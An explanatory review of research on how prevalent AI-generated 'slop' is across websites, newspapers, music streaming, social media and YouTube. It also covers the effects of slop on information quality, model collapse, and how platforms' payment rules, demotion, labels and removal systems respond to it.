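The dip probably reflects DeGenTWeb missing newer AI-generated sites rather than people going back to writing their own. In 2025, DeGenTWeb recognised nearly all of 45 test sites made with Wix's AI website builder, but it missed all 67 that the researchers made in September 2026, after Wix had overhauled the builder. Pangram's commercial detector recognised the new sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

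Some older sites have switched to AI-generated text. In a study of 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, the later pages looked clearly more like AI text on 14% of the sites. With the page dates shuffled at random, only about 1% of sites met the same test.

About 80% of the AI-dominated sites in the Common Crawl sample had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 60% of other sites. One group of 18 sites that earned advertising revenue for the same account had published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Many of the other AI-dominated sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics, whose AI-generated text isn't necessarily slop.

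### Newspapers

US newspapers used AI less than the web as a whole did, at least in 2025. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers that summer and found AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly in small local papers.

The share of news that is AI-generated varies widely by subject. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*, which presents data from the company and the University of Maryland, reports the highest share for weather, at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. The share was about 5% each for crime and religion, and 4.3% for war. Editors may be more cautious with sensitive stories, or weather reports may be easier to automate.

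Pangram found AI-generated text in 4.5% of opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between June and September 2025. Guest writers used it more than staff did.

The newspaper data are more than a year old, and AI use on the web has grown quickly since. The current share could be well above 9%, but AI use may not have grown as fast in newspapers as on small business websites.

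### Songs that almost nobody plays

AI-generated content can make up a much larger share of uploads than of what people see or hear. In November 2025 the music streaming service Deezer said it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, or 34% of all uploads. Those songs accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent. Fraudsters use bots to play songs and collect the royalties. If 70% were fraudulent, real listeners' plays of these songs made up about 0.15% of all listening.

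AI songs may get few plays for reasons other than listeners rejecting them. New songs compete with decades of older ones, so most new songs by humans also get few plays. Deezer keeps AI songs out of its automated recommendations, which makes them harder to discover. A fairer test would compare human and AI songs that unknown artists uploaded in the same week and that had the same chance of being recommended.

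Deezer identifies AI-generated uploads with its own detector, which may miss songs from generators it wasn't designed to recognise. But even if it missed half of the AI songs, and listeners played those as rarely as the ones it detected, AI's share of listening would be only about 1%.

### Exposure on the web and in search results

People visit some web pages far more than others, so AI's share of what they read could be quite different from its share of pages. PageRank can roughly adjust for this because it estimates how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each website. Over the whole period Visokay and colleagues studied, the best-connected sites had about 4% of the pages but would have received 30% of this imaginary reader's time.

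If AI text becomes steadily more common from the best-connected group to the least, a rough calculation from the paper's figures has the imaginary reader meeting it on between 16% and 21% of pages, instead of 24%. Real readers, however, use search engines, follow links from social media and return to sites they know, rather than clicking links at random.

Search results are a better guide to what people could read. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random how-to articles. An AI-dominated site appeared in the top 10 results for 44% of searches and in the top 20 for 64%.

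A much smaller share of the results came from AI sites, since one such site among 20 is enough for a search to count. Of the 18,169 sites that the researchers could classify, 13.6% were AI-dominated. Bing didn't seem to push these sites down the page much, since their median position was 12th, compared with 11th for other sites. How-to questions may attract unusually many AI sites, and most people don't look at all 20 results. (On TikTok, AI Forensics found AI-generated imagery in about a quarter of search results.)

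### Exposure on social media

Pangram's browser extension gives a closer measure of what people see because it checks posts on LinkedIn, X, Reddit, Medium and Substack as users scroll past them. Some users agreed to share their results, which covered 1,002,627 posts. Pangram flagged 13.8% of these posts as AI-generated, according to PPC Land.

Long posts were more likely to be AI-generated on most of the platforms. Among posts of more than 250 words, Pangram classified 41% as fully AI-generated on LinkedIn, 31% on Medium, 29% on X, 13% on Reddit and 10% on Substack, according to The Decoder. LinkedIn accounted for about a third of the posts in the data but 62% of those flagged.

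On Reddit, AI wrote 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion. Replies made up 72% of the posts scanned, and people wrote 98% of those replies. A user who reads mainly opening posts will therefore see much more AI text than one who reads the replies.

LinkedIn's high share may be due to the AI writing tool the company built into its post editor. Professionals may also feel pressure to post regularly even when they have little to say. Originality.ai, another detection company, classed 54% of long LinkedIn posts as "likely AI" in January 2026, but it looked at only 99 influential profiles.

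A high share of AI-generated posts doesn't necessarily mean a high share of slop. For example, a nurse who isn't confident in English might have a chatbot turn detailed notes about her work into a post that her colleagues find useful.

Pangram counted each post only once, however many people saw it, so the 13.8% isn't quite a measure of exposure either. Suppose users saw 100 different posts, 14 of them by AI. If each human post appeared on three people's screens and each AI post on one, AI posts would make up about 5% of what people saw. If each AI post appeared on three screens and each human post on one, the figure would be about 33%. Pangram also excluded posts of fewer than 50 words, which leaves out most jokes, captions and quick replies. People are less likely to use AI for these, so AI's share of all posts is probably lower than 13.8%.

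False positives are a smaller problem. Pangram estimates that its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. Even if the actual rate were 100 times as high, and the detector caught every AI post, correcting for the errors would lower the share only from 13.8% to 12.9%. Any AI posts the detector missed would make the true share higher.

The makeup of the sample is harder to correct for, because people chose to install an AI detector and then to share their data. At least some were probably paying customers, since *The Pope’s Warnings About AI Were AI-Generated, a Detection Tool Claims* reports that scanning posts during scrolling was part of a $20-a-month plan. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argued in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the results are a lower bound, because people who install a detector care more about AI content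 and are more likely to block those who post it.

This is plausible, but the bias could also go the other way. Someone may install the extension because their feed is already full of AI posts, or because they work in technology and follow people who use AI heavily. The sample also seems to include a lot of LinkedIn use. Someone who reads only Reddit would see a rate closer to the 4.4% that Pangram found there than to 13.8%. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when people think AI content is everywhere. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, but not a reason to dismiss the data.

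Researchers may soon be able to measure how much AI-generated content people see in their social media feeds. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, the *Social AI Feed Detector* extension records posts in invited participants' X and LinkedIn feeds, along with likes and other engagement, in a database hosted by Rutgers University. Inviting participants could produce a more representative sample than relying on Pangram's customers. But the extension uses Pangram's detector, so it won't provide an independent check on which posts are AI-generated.

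### Exposure on YouTube

Pangram's data cover only text. For video, the most widely quoted figures come from Kapwing, which in 2025 examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 in total. It found that 278 of them, or about 2%, posted only AI slop.

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It classed about 21% as AI slop and 33% as "brainrot", a broader term for mindless, low-quality video. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the headline of an earlier PPC Land article put AI slop at one-third of the feed.

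The 2% and 21% figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 2% is a share of popular channels and excludes any that mix slop with other videos. The 21% is a share of individual videos, and a slop channel may upload dozens in the time a human animator needs to make one. Shorts are also especially cheap to generate.

A new account doesn't show what a typical user sees, because YouTube has no viewing history for it and has to base recommendations on what is popular with other people. Someone who has watched woodworking videos for five years will get quite different recommendations and may see almost no slop, while a toddler whose parents let the cat videos play may see far more than 21%. The result also comes from a single account, so we don't know how much it would vary by day or country.

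Kapwing's staff had to decide which videos were AI-generated and which of those were bad. The editors in Shaib and colleagues' study hardly agreed on what counted as slop in text, so a different team might well have reached a different percentage for the same 500 videos. Kapwing also sells video-editing software, including AI tools, and a striking statistic about AI video is good publicity for it.

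## What does AI slop do to the quality of information?

AI slop could contain more errors than other content, make online content sound alike, bury better sources, or leave people unsure what to believe. The best-supported findings so far are that AI text is more uniform in meaning and more cheerful than other text. The evidence is too weak to settle whether errors have become more common. Most studies cover AI-generated content in general, because software can't reliably pick out slop.

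### Accuracy and variety

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six common fears about AI text. They took 33 monthly samples of newly published English web pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They used the detector Pangram to estimate how much of each month's text involved AI, then checked whether months with more AI text also had more of each feared problem. They also surveyed 853 US adults about the fears.

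| Fear | What the researchers measured | Adults who agreed | Correlation with AI text | Clear evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas become more alike | Similarity of meaning between pages | 61% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 72% | 0.56 | Yes |
| Errors become more common | Share of checked claims that were false | 75% | −0.19 | No |
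| Pages link less to other sources | Links per 1,000 words | 70% | −0.12 | No |
| Text becomes padded | How far software can compress it | 61% | −0.02 | No |
| Writing styles converge | Overlap in three-character sequences | 83% | 0.24 | No |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For links, a strong negative correlation would have supported the fear. With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to be about 0.34 or larger to be distinguishable from chance, so a "no" in the table doesn't rule the problem out. The plausible range for writing style, roughly −0.1 to 0.5, includes the correlation the researchers found for meaning, so the most widely held fear could still be correct.

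To compare meanings, the researchers used software that turns each page into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for pages about similar things. They then scored the similarity of pairs of pages, from around 0 for unrelated pages to 1 for identical lists. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for other pages, but both scores are close to zero, so two random AI pages still have very little in common. The difference in tone is much larger, with AI pages scoring 0.70 for positive sentiment and other pages 0.34.

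The researchers measured these differences, but AI's role in causing them is only an inference. Small businesses use AI a lot, and a plumber's website is likely to be cheerful and to resemble other plumbers' websites whether or not AI writes it. Anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the rise in AI text. The researchers also worry that a web full of cheerful and similar text may marginalise dissent, but they didn't test this.

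Their test of accuracy was weak. An AI model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online each checked the claims from five pages. That makes at most 250 pages, or about eight pages and 38 claims a month. If human pages got 5% of their claims wrong and AI pages got twice as many wrong, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75% as AI's share of new pages rose from zero to 35%. But with 38 claims a month, the measured rate would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points by chance. The test would probably have missed the increase, so it is better evidence against a dramatic rise in errors than against a modest one.

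The survey can't fill this gap, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. Their answers also depended on their opinion of AI. Among those who agreed or disagreed with the six fears, 91% of people with an unfavourable view of AI agreed, compared with 71% of everyone else.

One Reddit user in Li and Banks's material gave an alarming account of parents who abandoned prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated advertisements. But we can't infer how often this happens from a single account that nobody has checked. We also can't infer it from the finding that AI-generated misinformation spreads somewhat further on X than other misinformation, because that finding covers only posts that were already misleading.

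### Can people still find good sources?

He and Govindan found that the AI-dominated sites common in Bing's results for how-to questions are less likely than other sites to try to bring visitors back, for instance with subscriptions, and seem to earn their money from one-off visits. Site owners who don't expect visitors to return have little reason to make sure their instructions work. The researchers didn't check the instructions, so this is an inference from the owners' incentives.

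AI tools that answer questions by searching the web cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four of these tools 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 73% of them. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged about 16% of those as AI-generated.

| Tool | Average pages cited per answer | Share flagged as AI-generated | AI-generated pages per answer |
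| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% | about 2.3 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% | about 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% | about 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% | about 1.1 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. ChatGPT has the lowest share, but it cites so many pages that its average answer includes about as many AI-generated ones as Gemini's. Its share is an underestimate, because the total includes pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract. Health had the highest share of any topic, at 16.3%, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11.1%.

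The 16% may also be too low. The researchers tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, and flagged no human-written pages, the true figure would be about 23%. That is still below the share Visokay and colleagues found, which was about a third of English web pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text. The tools may therefore be choosing AI pages less often than if they picked pages at random, though the two studies used different detectors and definitions.

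These tools cite AI-generated pages, but the researchers didn't test the pages' accuracy, so we don't know whether citing them makes the tools' answers worse. Some of the flagged pages were on earth.gov and in the US National Institutes of Health's archive of research papers. A medical paper that a scientist polished with AI may be reliable. Another 28 flagged pages were on factually.co, which calls itself an AI-powered research tool and says on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." When one AI tool cites another's output, a reader may think that two independent sources agree.

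Almost all of the pages flagged as AI-generated came from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the flagged pages. A tool could avoid most AI text by citing only famous sites, but its users would see fewer pages that people had written with care for small sites.

Historians say AI-generated videos are burying their work on YouTube. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes a two-hour video with 2.3 million views that was supposedly about how medieval peasants survived the cold, but moved on to Anne Boleyn and the American colonies. Its AI narrator malfunctioned, waking a reporter who had fallen asleep to YouTube. The next night, the reporter's homepage was full of similar channels, such as Sleepless Historian and The Snoozetorian.

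Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, told 404 Media that someone using AI can make in a day what would take six months by hand, and that the results are often inaccurate. At that pace, an AI producer could upload about 180 videos for each one of his. If each got 1% as many views as Kelly's video, together they would get almost twice as many views as his.

Those views hurt Kelly only if the viewers would otherwise have watched him or another historian. 404 Media doesn't report how many views or how much income he lost. The reporter's homepage is weak evidence too, because playing one of these videos for over an hour could have prompted YouTube to recommend more. Li and Banks quote a Reddit user with the same complaint, that AI had made it "basically impossible to find decent content with ACTUAL history". These accounts from creators and viewers make it plausible that AI videos are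 crowding out historians, but the effect still needs measuring.

Slop can waste people's time even when it contains no errors. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how programmers discuss the problem, argues that individual developers and companies gain from using AI while their combined output damages resources that everyone shares. If a volunteer who maintains free software receives 50 correct but pointless AI-written suggestions a week, and each takes ten minutes to read, she loses more than eight hours a week.

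### Trust

In the experiment for *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, researchers put 680 US participants into groups of five on a simulated social platform. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one of four AI tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or conversation starters.

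Comments in the chatbot groups averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. But all four tools led to more "dislike" reactions, and participants in the chatbot and conversation-starter groups found other people's comments less informative and lower in quality. Suggested replies did best, with more "love" reactions and slightly better ratings for replies. The researchers also report that after AI was used in a thread, the quality of later conversation fell, even among people who weren't using the tool.

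Only 13% to 16% of comments in the chatbot groups directly overlapped with the chatbot's text, so pasting can't fully explain the lower ratings. Suspicion may also have contributed, since participants in the AI groups thought around 40% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without AI tools. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of suspicion from the possibility that people marked comments down for being longer and more generic.

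The measured harm is to perceived quality, but the comments may even have been more accurate, since about a quarter of requests to the chatbot were for fact-checking.

The larger fear is that people will stop trusting true information as well. Dolezal and colleagues mention the "liar's dividend", the benefit a dishonest person gets from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake, as when a politician caught on video says that AI made the video. They suggest that this loss of trust may be a more immediate threat than an increase in falsehoods, but their study didn't measure trust. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, also warn that slop adds to information overload, which researchers had linked to poorer judgement and lower trust long before generative AI.

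Telling people to be suspicious of everything has drawbacks. *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026), a magazine article from the University of California, Davis, describes research on the limits and downsides of constant scepticism. If someone who can barely distinguish real clips from AI ones becomes more suspicious, she will reject more fakes, but also more genuine footage.

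### Do human creators lose out?

If slop drives good creators away, information could get worse even for people who never look at it, but the evidence for this is thin. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, reports that AI-generated items are flooding CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, but that hardly anyone is buying them. Human sellers there may be losing few sales directly to AI, although buyers may have to scroll past more rubbish to find the human-made models.

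CGTrader probably isn't a good guide to social media. Someone who pays for a 3D model has a reason to inspect it, but someone watching a free ten-second cat video may move on before noticing any errors. So slop should compete better for views than for sales. AI-generated songs on Deezer are a partial exception, because subscribers rarely play them even though doing so costs nothing extra.

Paying creators for training AI on their work might not protect them from losing customers to AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) mathematically models a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated content trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it needs creators to keep making sales, or they may leave and take their data with them. Once it pays them for data, it can raise the price of their work and push customers towards the AI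 version without losing the creators. In some cases, the creators lose all their customers but are still better off because of the data payments.

The result depends on the model's assumptions, including that the platform sets prices, which YouTube and TikTok don't do for most videos. Neither the model nor the evidence from CGTrader shows whether human creators are earning less, posting less or leaving. To find out, researchers could follow the same creators over several years and compare subjects flooded with AI videos, such as history videos meant to help people sleep, with subjects that have few of them.

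### Model collapse

AI companies train language models partly on text from the web, so slop might also damage future models. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. Rare material tends to disappear first.

Suppose one in every 100 web pages mentions a certain rare disease, and a very simple model learns from 100 random pages. There is a 37% chance that none of those pages mentions the disease, in which case the model will never write about it. If each later model learns only from the previous one's output, none of them can learn about the disease either. But if half of each model's training pages are new ones written by people, each new model has about a 40% chance of being trained on a page that mentions the disease.

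The best-known demonstration came in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models on each other's output and found that their output gradually stopped reflecting the original data. Other work from 2024 explored a simple remedy, which is to add the AI-generated data to the old data instead of replacing it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reviews this work and argues that accumulating data can't make models better from one generation to the next, even if it prevents collapse.

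*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in one simplified case, where the data follow a bell curve and AI-generated data completely replace the real data in every generation. While the damage is still small, doubling the number of generations makes the minimum damage about four times as large. These results change if even 1% of the data is real.

Researchers still don't know exactly how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing Model Collapse* that an earlier formula for the minimum can become meaningless for data as complex as language. They derive a new formula using a measure of distance designed for probabilities, such as the probability of each possible next word, and conclude that the required ratio differs from the one the earlier work implied.

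Experiments give a rough idea of how much AI-generated training data models can tolerate. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) trained language models of several sizes on data that was up to 50% AI-generated. With up to 20%, all of them stayed within 3% of their normal performance, and larger models tolerated about twice as much AI-generated data as smaller ones for the same drop in performance. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) trained successive models on medical data that was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% real. Models trained on more real data preserved more of the original variety. Filtering out poor AI-generated samples also helped, even when only 25% of the data was real.

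*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) suggests allowing 60% to 90% AI-generated data for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning.

AI's share of new websites, about 35% in Dolezal and colleagues' data, is above some of these limits. But developers can filter new websites before training on them, and they still have all the text from before ChatGPT. The researchers also note that the later stages of training mostly use data made for the purpose, and that text from many different models may not do the same damage as a single model's own output.

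Researchers have measured model collapse in laboratory experiments, but on the web it is still only a concern. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 even as AI text has spread, so if slop is holding them back, developers have so far more than made up for it.

### The case for slop

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers and colleagues argue that slop keeps spreading, even though it seems to have little value, because people want more content than humans can supply. There are already more videos than anyone could watch, but many people would enjoy something so specific that nobody has bothered to make it.

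Using the figures from the section on producers, suppose 2,000 people would each watch one video about a particular branch railway, and YouTube pays $2 per thousand views. The video earns $4, so a person who spends $200 making it loses $196, while someone who generates it for $1 makes $3. Without AI, those 2,000 people would have no such video. Three-hour history videos for insomniacs may be a similar case, since few historians want to spend months on a video meant to help people fall asleep.

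Kommers and colleagues also defend slop as culture. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch, meaning cheap and formulaic popular art, as a parasite on real culture. His targets included the songs of Tin Pan Alley and the paintings of Norman Rockwell. Many of those songs are now part of the "Great American Songbook", and Rockwell has his own museum. Kommers and colleagues argue that people can find meaning in slop too, for instance by generating a picture of themselves walking on the moon to express how they feel. Weedon and colleagues make a similar point about tabloids, memes and reality television, which critics dismissed before deciding that they mattered. According to Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, new media have brought floods of rubbish for centuries, but audiences adapted each time and some of the excess became art.

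This is a good argument against assuming that all slop is worthless, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect slop to turn out well on the whole. We remember Rockwell because his work lasted, and we have forgotten most 1930s kitsch. Slop can also serve a function without doing good. Kommers and colleagues' own examples include dictators who want more propaganda and employees who want to produce reports that nobody needs.

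*Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* (Nishal, Sax and Kieslich, 2026) is a direct reply to the defence of AI slop, criticising it both on its own terms and from outside. In Li and Banks's summary, the objection is that the defence risks overlooking the platforms and social conditions that produce slop, as well as hidden social harms, threats to privacy and the erosion of creative communities.

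Platforms' recommendations make slop's view counts a less reliable measure of how much people want it. If 2,000 people search for a video about a branch railway, they clearly want one, but if a recommender system shows a crying kitten to 100 million people and many of them watch for eight seconds, the views partly reflect the system's recommendations. Li and Banks found that some viewers do enjoy slop, but view counts alone don't measure how many would miss it.

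So and Long, who helped write the original paper, now put more emphasis on a harm. According to a published summary of *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (2026), they argue that AI-generated content is now so common and so competent on the surface that people can't rely on the signs they once used to judge quality. Fluent writing and a well-designed page, for example, used to suggest that someone had made an effort. So and Long still reject treating AI-generated content as pollution to filter out, because its value depends on who makes it, who uses it and why.

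### What does slop replace?

The web was full of bad content before ChatGPT. Clickbait sites used misleading headlines to attract visitors, and content farms paid freelancers a few dollars to write thin articles on popular search terms. The harm from an AI-generated page therefore depends on what people would have read without it.

How AI-generated content affects readers depends on what it replaces. If an AI-generated page about bleeding a radiator replaces one that a freelancer copied from three other websites, readers lose little and may even gain, because the AI version could be clearer. If an AI-generated video replaces one that Kelly researched for six months, they lose a lot. If it replaces nothing, as with the branch railway, they may be better off. Prevalence figures don't distinguish these cases. Dolezal and colleagues' data show no clear rise in errors, which we would expect if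 AI mostly replaced equally unreliable pages, or if the test was too small to detect a rise.

AI slop can do harm even if it is no worse than earlier junk, because there can be so much more of it. Suppose a search returns 10 good pages and 10 bad ones. If producers add 20 AI pages that are as bad as the existing bad ones, the good pages are all still there, but the chance that a random click lands on one falls from 50% to 25%. The effect in practice depends on how well search engines and recommender systems separate good pages from bad ones.

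## Do platform rules, labels and laws reduce AI slop?

Platforms have removed some slop, limited the reach of more and stopped paying for certain kinds, but there is very little evidence that people now see less of it. The main evidence that they do is a figure from LinkedIn, which depends on the company's own judgement of what counts as slop. Researchers have tested AI labels more thoroughly than other measures, and platforms still miss a large share of AI-generated content.

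*Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-generated content. The largest platforms have since added more.

| Measure | Examples | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | YouTube refuses to pay for mass-produced videos | Announcements and a few creators' impressions |
| Reach | LinkedIn demotes slop | The company reports 40% fewer views of it |
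| Reach | Snapchat and Meta restrict recommendations | Announcements |
| Removal | YouTube and Spotify delete spam | Counts of deletions, but not of what remains |
| User controls | Pinterest lets users turn down AI images | Announcements and one journalist's experience |
| Labels | Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI posts | Independent tests of coverage, and conflicting studies of how people react |

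### Payment

Many people make slop for the money, so platforms should be able to discourage them by refusing to pay for it. The producer in the earlier example, who spent $100 on a hundred videos and earned $250 from one hit, would lose $100 if the platform paid nothing. This would have little effect on producers who earn their money elsewhere, for instance by selling supplements or courses.

YouTube doesn't pay for mass-produced, templated videos that involve no human creative input. This "inauthentic content" policy is a new name for older rules on repetitious content. Constantin reports that YouTube applies it to whole channels, so a pattern in a creator's last 30 uploads can end payment for every video. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*, YouTube clarified in July 2026 which types of content can't earn money. In December it stopped paying for AI-generated music.

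None of the people who spoke to 404 Media about AI-generated history videos had noticed any change from YouTube's crackdown on mass-produced content. This is weak evidence that the crackdown failed, since they can't see which channels YouTube has stopped paying or how many producers have given up.

On 13 April 2026, Snapchat deleted several quality requirements for monetised content, according to *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* (Duong, 2026). For example, audio must still relate to the content but no longer has to be clearly audible. Three months later, Snapchat restricted AI-generated videos, so it tightened its rules on how videos are made after loosening some of its rules on quality.

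### Reach

A platform can also leave a post up but recommend it to fewer people. Fortune (2026) reported that LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to the options menu on posts on 30 July 2026. LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said the reports would help the company tune its models, because slop is hard to define and the definition keeps changing. LinkedIn also said it was withdrawing a tool that used AI to "enhance" posts and replacing it with a proofreader.

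*Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the button reached that total in its first two weeks. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the site's registered users. Srinivasan said that members' views of what LinkedIn classified as slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks.

This is the best outcome figure from any platform, but LinkedIn was adjusting its classifier while using it to measure the result. If the new version recognised fewer slop posts, the figure would fall without any change in members' feeds. Pangram could check this independently by repeating its browser measurement, which predates the button, to see whether AI's share of LinkedIn posts has dropped.

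Snapchat's restriction is stricter, but it depends on how a video was made. Since July 2026, wholly AI-generated videos have been ineligible for recommendation on Spotlight, its short-video feed, according to Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026). People can still upload them, but Snapchat will show them only to the creator's existing followers, reports The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. The rule therefore limits the reach of even a carefully planned AI film, but not of human-made clickbait. Videos that people edit with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible, PPC Land notes.

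Meta's latest rule addresses deception. On 2 December 2026, Meta said Facebook and Instagram would stop recommending realistic AI-generated content that creators had failed to label. When Meta detects such a post, it notifies the creator, who can add a label or request a review to make the post eligible for recommendation again. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that creators who repeatedly fail to label posts can face restrictions on their whole profile or page. The rule covers images, video and audio, whereas Meta's earlier help page required labels for realistic video and audio but not for still images.

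Many slop creators can comply with this rule without improving their content. Instagram exempts cartoons and other clearly stylised content, and says that labels won't reduce a post's reach (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Garilao's cartoon kitten probably needs no label, and someone who mass-produces realistic videos can keep their reach by labelling them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, also questions whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, because the company has repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos depicting abuse.

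In March 2026, YouTube also began testing a pop-up that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video feels like AI slop. Constantin reports that YouTube has not explained how it will use the answers. Viewers may be able to judge whether they found a video worthless even if they can't tell whether AI made it.

### Removal

YouTube's best-known purge of AI slop channels is smaller and less certain than its coverage suggests. Kapwing identified 16 large channels that had vanished or lost their videos by January 2026. Particle News reports that 11 had disappeared and five remained as empty channels, whereas Constantin reports that YouTube terminated all 16. Ground News' *Online Platforms Offer Filtering to Fight AI Slop* says it was unclear whether YouTube had removed the channels. Channel owners can also delete videos themselves, perhaps to avoid a penalty.

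Some removals have followed journalists' investigations. In October 2025 YouTube removed 13 channels after Indicator investigated false or misleading videos about police officers getting their comeuppance. In February 2026 it banned six channels and demonetised four after another Indicator report. These cases suggest that YouTube will act when someone points out a problem, but that its own systems had missed the channels or let them stay.

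Rogelberg reports that Spotify said it had deleted 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs over 12 months, compared with an estimated 100 million uploads on the service. The number of deletions doesn't show how much AI-generated music Spotify removed, because a spammer can also upload the same human recording many times.

### Google's system for removing groups of channels

The largest removal figure for AI-generated video comes from Google researchers. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that a system terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. They identify the platform only as "a major Online Video Platform". Google owns YouTube but has not confirmed that YouTube is the platform, according to Outlook Respawn.

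The system looks for groups of channels because spammers can use AI to make endless variations on one video. A filter that searches for exact copies will miss them, but the channels may still behave alike. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in a fuller paper with the same title, describe the process:

1. Software groups accounts that one person or script probably controls, using clues such as the timing of their activity and how they connect to the platform.
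2. An AI model condenses each channel's video frames, sound, transcripts and upload pattern into a short text summary. It looks for repeated storylines and uploads too frequent for a person to make by hand.
3. A language model reads the summaries and scores the channel.
4. The system acts automatically on clear cases and sends uncertain ones to human reviewers.

This process doesn't examine pixels for traces of AI, so it avoids some of the weaknesses of image and video detectors. It can also be updated quickly when spammers switch to a new generator. But it mainly targets coordinated mass production, so someone who posts slop on a single channel might escape it.

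Mathur and colleagues report several measures of accuracy, including that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. If that rate applied to all 130,000 terminated YouTube channels, fewer than 1,300 would have been reinstated. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* notes that the rate leaves out creators who never appealed or who appealed and lost, so the true number of mistakes could be higher.

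They also set the threshold for automatic penalties so that 92% to 95% of flags would be correct. At those rates, 130,000 flagged channels would include 6,500 to 10,400 mistakes. Wrongful terminations would probably be fewer, since the system also requires evidence of coordination and sends some cases to human reviewers. In tests, the system automatically penalized 83% of offending AI-narrated stories and 68% of sexual slop.

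Another version of the abstract, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), gives a false positive rate below 0.05% on a test set of 16,250 candidate channels a week. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag at most about eight channels a week, even if every candidate were legitimate. This version describes an evaluation and doesn't mention the 130,000 terminations, so its error rate and that total can't be assumed to come from the same test.

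The researchers don't report how many views the terminated channels had or how many similar channels remained. Removing 130,000 channels could change people's feeds a lot, or very little if few people watched the channels and their owners soon opened new ones.

### User controls

Platforms could instead let people who dislike AI-generated content avoid it. Li and Banks mention Pinterest's filtering tools, and Particle News reports that TikTok was testing a slider to reduce AI-generated videos in the For You feed. In July 2026, Substack announced a feature that uses Pangram's detector to estimate how much AI contributed to a post or comment, according to Rogelberg.

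Most big platforms still offer no simple way to hide everything with an AI label. According to a summary by AI Directory, a journalist at The Verge found filter settings on Pinterest and DeviantArt, but they were hard to find and many posts that looked AI-made still appeared. Indicator argues that filters could reduce the incentive to make slop if enough people used them, but few people are likely to use settings that are hard to find.

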